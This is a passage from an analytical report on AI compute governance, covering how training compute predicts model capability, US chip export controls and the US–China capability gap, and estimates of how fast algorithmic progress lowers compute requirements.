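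The study excludes ten such models, including OpenAI's o1. When they are included, frontier progress appears less dependent on compute, although compute remains the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks.

The choice of benchmark also makes compute look more important. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, which large models pick up from large amounts of text. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute accounted for less of the best model's performance, at 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress contributed a factor of 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers can train models directly for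 mathematics, and some evidently did this much better than others.

The developer term, or "secret sauce," includes good datasets and teacher models as well as technique, so Nvidia's high score partly reflects compute it had spent on other models. DeepSeek scored low, but probably lower than it should have, because the study overcounts the compute behind DeepSeek-V3. These ingredients differ for a government because a company can restrict access to a teacher model, but a departing employee may take a training method with them.

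### The best score a budget can buy

An official who learns that a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP available for training will want to know how capable the resulting model *could* be, so average scores may be the wrong measure. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and their own tests of more than 2,000 models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after post-training.

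The analysis does not use the single best score because that score is often the result of luck or cheating. A modified one-billion-parameter Llama model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute behind Olmo 3, the estimated ceilings are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the ceiling hold for later models? |
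|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Mostly, after an early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test whether the ceiling was stable, Zhang and colleagues drew it using models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If it had not changed, 2% of the newer models should have exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. Each test covered only the next few months, but the ceilings also held for most of the extra models, which run to March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception.

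The dates explain the apparent conflict between this result and the sevenfold gain from shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. In the MIT regression, the period term is 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for the next nine months, so the whole gain came before the middle of 2024. Zhang and colleagues' first comparison starts from models released up to June 2024, by which time the gain had already happened.

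Post-training explains why mathematics behaves differently. On MMLU-Pro, models straight out of pre-training already score close to the ceiling, so post-training has little to add. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval they start far below it. Small models show the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. (This comparison fixes the size of the model and not its compute, and newer small models train on much more text.)

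Among the frontier models that Zhang and colleagues studied, many of them closed, scores on a hard subset of GPQA rose clearly with training compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME did not rise with compute.

A pre-training budget gives a fairly reliable upper limit on capabilities that depend on broad knowledge, at least over a year or two. For skills that developers can train using automatic checks, officials would have to keep re-estimating the limit, and might find that it had moved a long way. The estimates are also based on published models, so a developer with an unusual method could exceed them, and nobody else would know until the model was released.

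### The final run is a small part of the bill

All these studies measure the compute used to train one finished model. Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much this earlier work costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used accounts that both published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later. The figure for OpenAI comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors.

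| Developer | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs alone understate OpenAI's lead over MiniMax in compute spending. By these figures, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on final runs but 35 times as much on research and training compute overall.

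The larger total should predict who reaches the frontier first better than the final-run figure does. A developer at the frontier does not know which method will work at the next scale, so it has to spend compute on experiments that fail. More experiments should lead to a better recipe, which would appear in the MIT regression as "secret sauce" even though it came from compute. The total also includes teacher models and synthetic data, which the final-run figure leaves out.

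The very largest training runs have not reliably produced the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was among the largest and did not clearly beat its rivals. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), while the very largest runs grew about fivefold a year. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even as its projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

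Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a more detailed case for total compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer company could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. But richer companies also invent and copy, and they can afford more experiments. The essay concludes that these routes might partly offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute but probably would not fully make up for it, though it notes that the evidence is limited.

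Nobody has yet tested whether a company's total compute predicts its capability, as Mertens and colleagues did for training compute, because too few companies disclose their totals. Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments could account for 90% of the spending but well under 90% of the arithmetic. Capability also affects compute, since a company with the best model attracts the investors and customers who pay for its next chips. A strong correlation between total compute and capability would therefore not prove that restricting compute holds a company back as much as the correlation suggests.

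For followers, the cost of the final training run may be the more useful number, because once a leader has shown that something works, others can skip many of the failed experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure of $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure is therefore closer to the cost of repeating the work than of doing it first.

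If followers save this way, final runs should be a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction, though its share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Z.ai does not fit it. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

A government could estimate the total from chip purchases and cloud contracts without knowing what each chip is doing. It would have to allow for chips that serve customers, which cost OpenAI a reported $1.8 billion in 2024. It would also have to update the figures often, because spending is growing fast. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the company's 2025 budget.

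## What have chip export controls done to the capability gap?

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips, while American developers can buy as many as they can afford. This is the closest thing to an experiment on restricting compute, but it is a messy one because the rules changed several times, many chips reached China anyway, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in money and staff as well as in chips. No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

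### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered both AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two makers of advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar restrictions, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). American pressure had already stopped ASML from delivering its most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first in 2019.

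The limits on chips were easier to get around. The 2022 rules barred chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The US closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

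The US government then stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it allowed them in exchange for China restarting shipments of vital supply-chain materials, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

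This time Beijing refused, ordering a block on H200 imports in January 2026 and telling companies to avoid buying the chips unless necessary. On 22 April Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. So part of the shortage that Chinese developers faced in 2026 was their own government's choice. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) still described the American curbs as tightening.

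### How big is the gap in compute?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, partly because it had more money. Z.ai's revenue that year was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But money does not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money and was instead the bans on advanced chips.

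Physical sites give a second measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and used their cooling capacity to estimate that the site has 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings, three of them running. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that the site probably holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

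Horinger is still big enough for a large training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the whole site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, nearly seven times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a leading Chinese model of 2025. This calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that engineers can use Huawei's chips as efficiently as Nvidia's and that the site has no other customers. Even so, this kind of shortage probably does less to prevent a single large run than to limit other uses of compute, such as failed experiments, synthetic data and service to customers.

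The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

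China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the US. The gap is about twofold in data-centre capacity but 25-fold in chip output, which suggests that chips are the scarce input, as one would expect if the controls on chipmaking tools were working.

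### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

These comparisons omit some of the compute that Chinese developers use, and they count some foreign production as Chinese. AI Frontiers reports that until 2024 a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from Taiwan's TSMC. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. A 910C contains two processor dies, so those sales required about 2.4 million dies. The Taiwanese supply could have covered most of them, in which case Horinger is partly a product of failed enforcement.

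A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's Blackwell chips can rent remote access to them in a data centre abroad, which is simpler than smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) notes that US rules set no customer caps on such access. Nobody outside the industry knows how much Chinese developers rent, because cloud providers do not publish the figure or, as far as the paper's author knows, share it with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs identity checks on cloud customers to enforce even its existing policy.

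Huawei is also trying to make its own chips more useful. SemiAnalysis earlier found that DeepSeek ran most of its service on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. According to Somala and Bye, in September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its plan to put more compute into each chip, connect far more chips into a single system and improve the software. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

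The shortage is most visible in the service developers offer customers. DeepSeek restricted access to its API after releasing R1 in 2025, and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions in 2026 for lack of compute, according to Observatorio Global's *US-Chinese AI model*. But AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. The number of chips in the country is therefore a limited guide to how much compute its best developers can use.

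### How has the capability gap moved?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate gaps estimated by eye from Epoch AI's chart. The scores for August and November 2025 below come from Epoch AI's own data.

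| Date | Leading US model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 142 | about 139 (DeepSeek-R1) | about 3 |
| August 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) | 145 (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 5 |
| November 2025 | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 145 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 9 |
| Mid-2026 | 163 (Claude Fable 5) | 158 (Kimi K3) | 5 |

The gap shrank a lot up to January 2025 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. Some of that movement is noise. R1's score has an uncertainty range of 137 to 141, so a change of two or three points means little. The widening in late 2025 looks more likely to be real, because the ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking do not overlap. American models kept improving while the best Chinese scores stayed near 145 from July to December. Chinese developers then gained 13 points in about seven months.

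A gap in points converts roughly into time. The 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took almost 14 months, so a five-point gap corresponds to three or four months. After Kimi K3's release, the newsletter Interconnects put the lag at three to five months, where people had previously debated six to nine. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

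The American lead looked smaller on other measures. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) cited a public ranking that placed Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

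Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. On three mathematics contests, both models scored at least 96% and were never more than three percentage points apart. DeepSeek scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on non-public abstract puzzles.

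To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It assumes that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* is

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. An easy test that every model passes then adds little information about which one is best. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 points and DeepSeek at 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The 460-point difference multiplies them by 14, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

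On this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and outsiders cannot check its private tests.

CAISI's later evaluations show Chinese developers getting closer without catching up. CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a larger gap in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to run its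 own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. Kimi K3's index score of 158 does not reflect this weakness.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not close the gap either. It trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale from the ECI, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

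### How far behind should a tenfold shortage leave a developer?

A lag of a few months may seem too small for a tenfold difference in compute. It is less surprising once growth is taken into account. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as a follower, both use the same methods, and everyone's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data) grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the difference:

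lag in years = ln R / ln g

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods add a further threefold, g is 13.5. A tenfold shortage then puts the follower ln 10 / ln 13.5, or 0.88, years behind. Distillation could shorten this lag. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap "several times", so the last column is based on an assumed threefold gap.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Lag with a tenfold compute gap | Lag if distillation cuts the gap to threefold |
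|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 10-fold | 7.3 months | 3.5 months |

The model is crude, but it shows why a short lag does not prove that the controls have failed. A constant compute ratio, however large, produces a constant lag, and the follower should fall further behind only if the ratio grows. Epoch AI weakly guessed in April 2026 that the overall ratio had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap had not changed much either.

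The table also shows that we can infer little about the cause of the lag from its length. We would expect a seven-month lag from fast-improving methods and no distillation, while a five-month lag fits slower improvement with a lot of distillation.

### Delay, failure or disguise?

One view is that the controls work, but slowly. Chinese developers had legally bought H800s and H20s, and many of the largest American data centres have only recently opened. On this view, the capability gap should widen over the next few years as the compute ratio grows. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. In April, Epoch AI thought the capability gap unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and quoted Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it might be widening. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap three months later, which counts against the prediction,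 though one release is weak evidence about a trend that should take years to appear.

Others think the controls have failed, at least to limit model quality. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that they had not seriously slowed Chinese progress, and Eye on China saw no significant gap at the frontier in 2026. One possible explanation is that smuggling and cloud rental have given Chinese developers much more compute than the public figures suggest, in which case better enforcement could still work. Another is that these developers need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, about a sixteenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5, which scored only five points higher. If Chinese developers do need less, the capability gap should stay small even as the compute gap grows.

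RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the strongest version of this forecast, predicting that China would match American models during 2025, but the year ended with a gap of about nine ECI points. Its larger argument was that the lasting American advantage would lie in total compute, which determines how widely a country can use its models. The shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot support this argument. Export controls could limit how many copies of a model a country runs, even if they do little to stop it from building an excellent one.

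A third possibility is that the controls do hold Chinese developers back, but distillation hides the effect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took this view in a joint report in November, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, likewise describes a large and growing compute deficit that Chinese developers try to offset. Anthropic says the same, though it competes with these developers and has an interest in tighter rules.

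If distillation is the main explanation, Chinese models should stay close behind American ones without overtaking them, do worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones, and fall back when American companies restrict access. The first two patterns are visible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's poor cyber results. But a model tuned for popular benchmarks would also do worse on unfamiliar tests, and a developer with less compute would also stay behind. SCSP, which is alarmed about distillation, accepts that benchmark data cannot show whether progress came from copying or from Chinese engineering.

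These explanations may all be partly right, but nobody has published the figures that would show how much each one contributes: how much compute Chinese developers rent, what most of them spend in total, and how their models would perform without any outputs from American models in the training data.

A pause by American developers would be more informative about the capability gap than another benchmark. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, a five-month lag would disappear in about five months. If it depends mostly on American models, Chinese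 developers would slow down too, which would mean that chip controls have delayed them more than the benchmarks suggest.

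## How fast do better algorithms lower the compute requirement?

How far behind a compute shortage leaves a developer depends on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Published estimates run from about threefold a year to sixtyfold. At a steady rate of g, the time a capability takes to fall in cost from C₀ to C₁ FLOP is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln g

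If a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundredfold reduction would bring that down to 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 29 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each. At that rate, a single H100 could perform about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the capability costs 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
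| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop covering this capability after 2.1 years at the slowest rate and after less than seven months at the fastest. The estimates differ this much partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

### Following the cheapest model

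The most direct method is to pick a test score and measure how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach it falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025.

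The results vary widely with the target score. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year for 20 points, 210-fold for 25, 17-fold for 30, and about 30,000-fold for 45. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds up, while the median is 16-fold.

The average depends heavily on the 45-point line, which is based on six models from less than seven months. The first is xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from one week of algorithmic progress. Removing this line and leaving the other weights unchanged lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

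Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had reached their scores by brute force, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. MIRI reran the analysis without those two models and found a 44-fold fall in compute, with the same median. Shah accepted that the two models did not explain the result, though he still preferred the median. He and MIRI made similar forecasts of the next year's fall in the compute needed for one high score. MIRI forecast 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and Shah forecast 13-fold.

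This method counts everything that helps a follower, including distillation and synthetic data from stronger models. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found is a similar measurement, since it relied on shrinking a larger model. The method also counts reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run the model. And because it always picks the model with the lowest training compute, any error that understates a model's compute directly affects the trend. An early version gave 200-fold until MIRI corrected a couple of wrong entries in the compute database.

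### Fitting a trend

The other method uses a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others used one in 2024 to estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a newer version to more recent models:

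C_m = k ln(F_m) + b

C_m is the capability score of model *m*, F_m is its training compute, k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When a developer trains several sizes of model with the same recipe, b stays the same, so k can be calculated from how the score changes with compute. Ho and colleagues used this k to work out b for other models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

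Three families of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). This estimate is very sensitive to k. It is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

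Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute isn't counted in the student's total. MIRI included them because future developers will also learn from existing models. MIRI's choice makes more sense for a government worried about developers catching up to the frontier, while Ho's suits one asking how fast the frontier would advance with a fixed supply of chips. The treatment of distilled models doesn't explain the whole difference between their estimates, though. Ho and colleagues also tried the lowest-compute-model method and got a median of about tenfold, which they considered less reliable than their main result.

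Fitted trends also usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the most compute have better or worse methods than others, the calculation attributes gains to the wrong cause. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho accepted that one of his own papers could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of as much as nine because of this problem, which the economist Parker Whitfill had pointed out.

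Ho's best guess in that essay was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for all training, including post-training, tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He added that the number might change from one day to the next. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of that to better algorithms. This suggests a lower rate than Ho's, but training costs may fall at a different rate from running costs.

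### What actually improved?

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the source of the gains. They built a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

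| Modern component | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| AdamW instead of SGD (rules for adjusting the parameters) | 1.87× |
| Normalising the numbers entering a layer instead of those leaving it | 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions used inside each layer) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

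Even these figures overstate the effects of the individual changes. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate effects predicted 3.43 times. They attribute the gap to components being suited to one another. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

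In total, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain this way, including improvements taken from other papers. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

The missing gains seem to come from changes that save more at larger scale. Before the Transformer, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at eight sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain follows a power law, f(C) ∝ Cˢ, these two points imply that

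s = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

The paper extends the trend to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its compute estimate for notable models in 2025, and estimates a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla ratio, which replaced an earlier rule that gave large models too little text, contributes nearly ten. All other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, which is within about a factor of three of the 2024 estimate.

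A match that close is somewhat suspicious. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the headline figures are extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude. A line through the two measurements above would put the Transformer's advantage at roughly 14,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, but a slope only a quarter shallower would make it 2,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers and almost no time tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

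However, some evidence suggests that scale plays an even larger role. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers, one that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute.

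The historical rate of efficiency gains depends partly on how fast training compute grew. Measured against an LSTM, Transformers look more efficient every year because developers train bigger ones, even if nobody improves the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency against the LSTM and nothing against an ordinary Transformer. Forethought adds that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the 21,400-fold gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it due to the original switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

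If a capability first appeared in a Transformer, its compute requirement already reflects this gain, so later developers need new methods or better data to lower it further. The threefold rate of 2012 to 2023 is therefore a weak guide to what happens next. But almost all the models in MIRI's data were Transformers too, and the compute needed to match them still fell quickly.

### Better data

Better data is the most likely explanation for most algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers improved their models mainly by replacing raw web text with carefully filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they cared about. He also sees signs that algorithms themselves have started to contribute more, such as DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism and a new optimiser called Muon. He notes that reinforcement learning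 fits both accounts, since it only started to work once better data had produced models good enough to succeed some of the time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea in September. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Changing both was equivalent to a 1.57-fold increase a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well below the 44-fold increase obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

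These rates are much lower than Ho's or MIRI's, and Patel and Han give several reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from changes that help at larger scales. Much of the work on model design went into keeping large training runs stable and within memory limits, which lets a developer use more compute without making each operation more productive. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and post-training.

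Their result for data may not hold at the frontier either. Removing bad text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare, but a large model can absorb more text of every quality. Forethought cites research that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by a blogger who admits to having no experience training language models, offers a rough check. The recent nanochat project matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The post attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software tuned to the hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). This split is guesswork, but excluding cheaper hardware leaves a hundredfold gain over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

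For a developer working alone, at small scale and with public methods, the compute requirement has probably fallen about twofold a year. The estimates of 10-fold or more describe developers who can also use recent post-training methods and, in MIRI's case, the output of stronger models. A government watching followers can reasonably assume a rate of roughly 10- to 20-fold a year as long as those stronger models remain available to learn from, but it shouldn't assume the same rate for a group cut off from them.

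### Wider access and a moving frontier

Because of the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, a lower compute requirement does not by itself close the gap between followers and leaders. Suppose one company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁴, and the requirement falls tenfold a year for both. In two years the smaller company can match the larger one's current model. By then the larger company, without buying more chips, can train a model that would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP at the start.

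Methods that help more at larger scales widen the gap between large and small developers. If a new method is worth a threefold increase in compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and a twelvefold increase at 10²⁶, and both companies adopt it, the small company's effective compute triples but the gap between them grows from 100-fold to 400-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

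Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets each improvement at the same time and that budgets stay constant. When they relax those assumptions, the leader does even better, because large developers can hire more of the best researchers, keep their discoveries secret, and increase spending faster than anyone else.

A performance ceiling can erase the lead. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a company with a thousand times more compute gains nothing by doing it slightly better. Some dangerous uses, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, may have a similar ceiling. The leader could still use its better model to build defences, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this would always work in biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped design.

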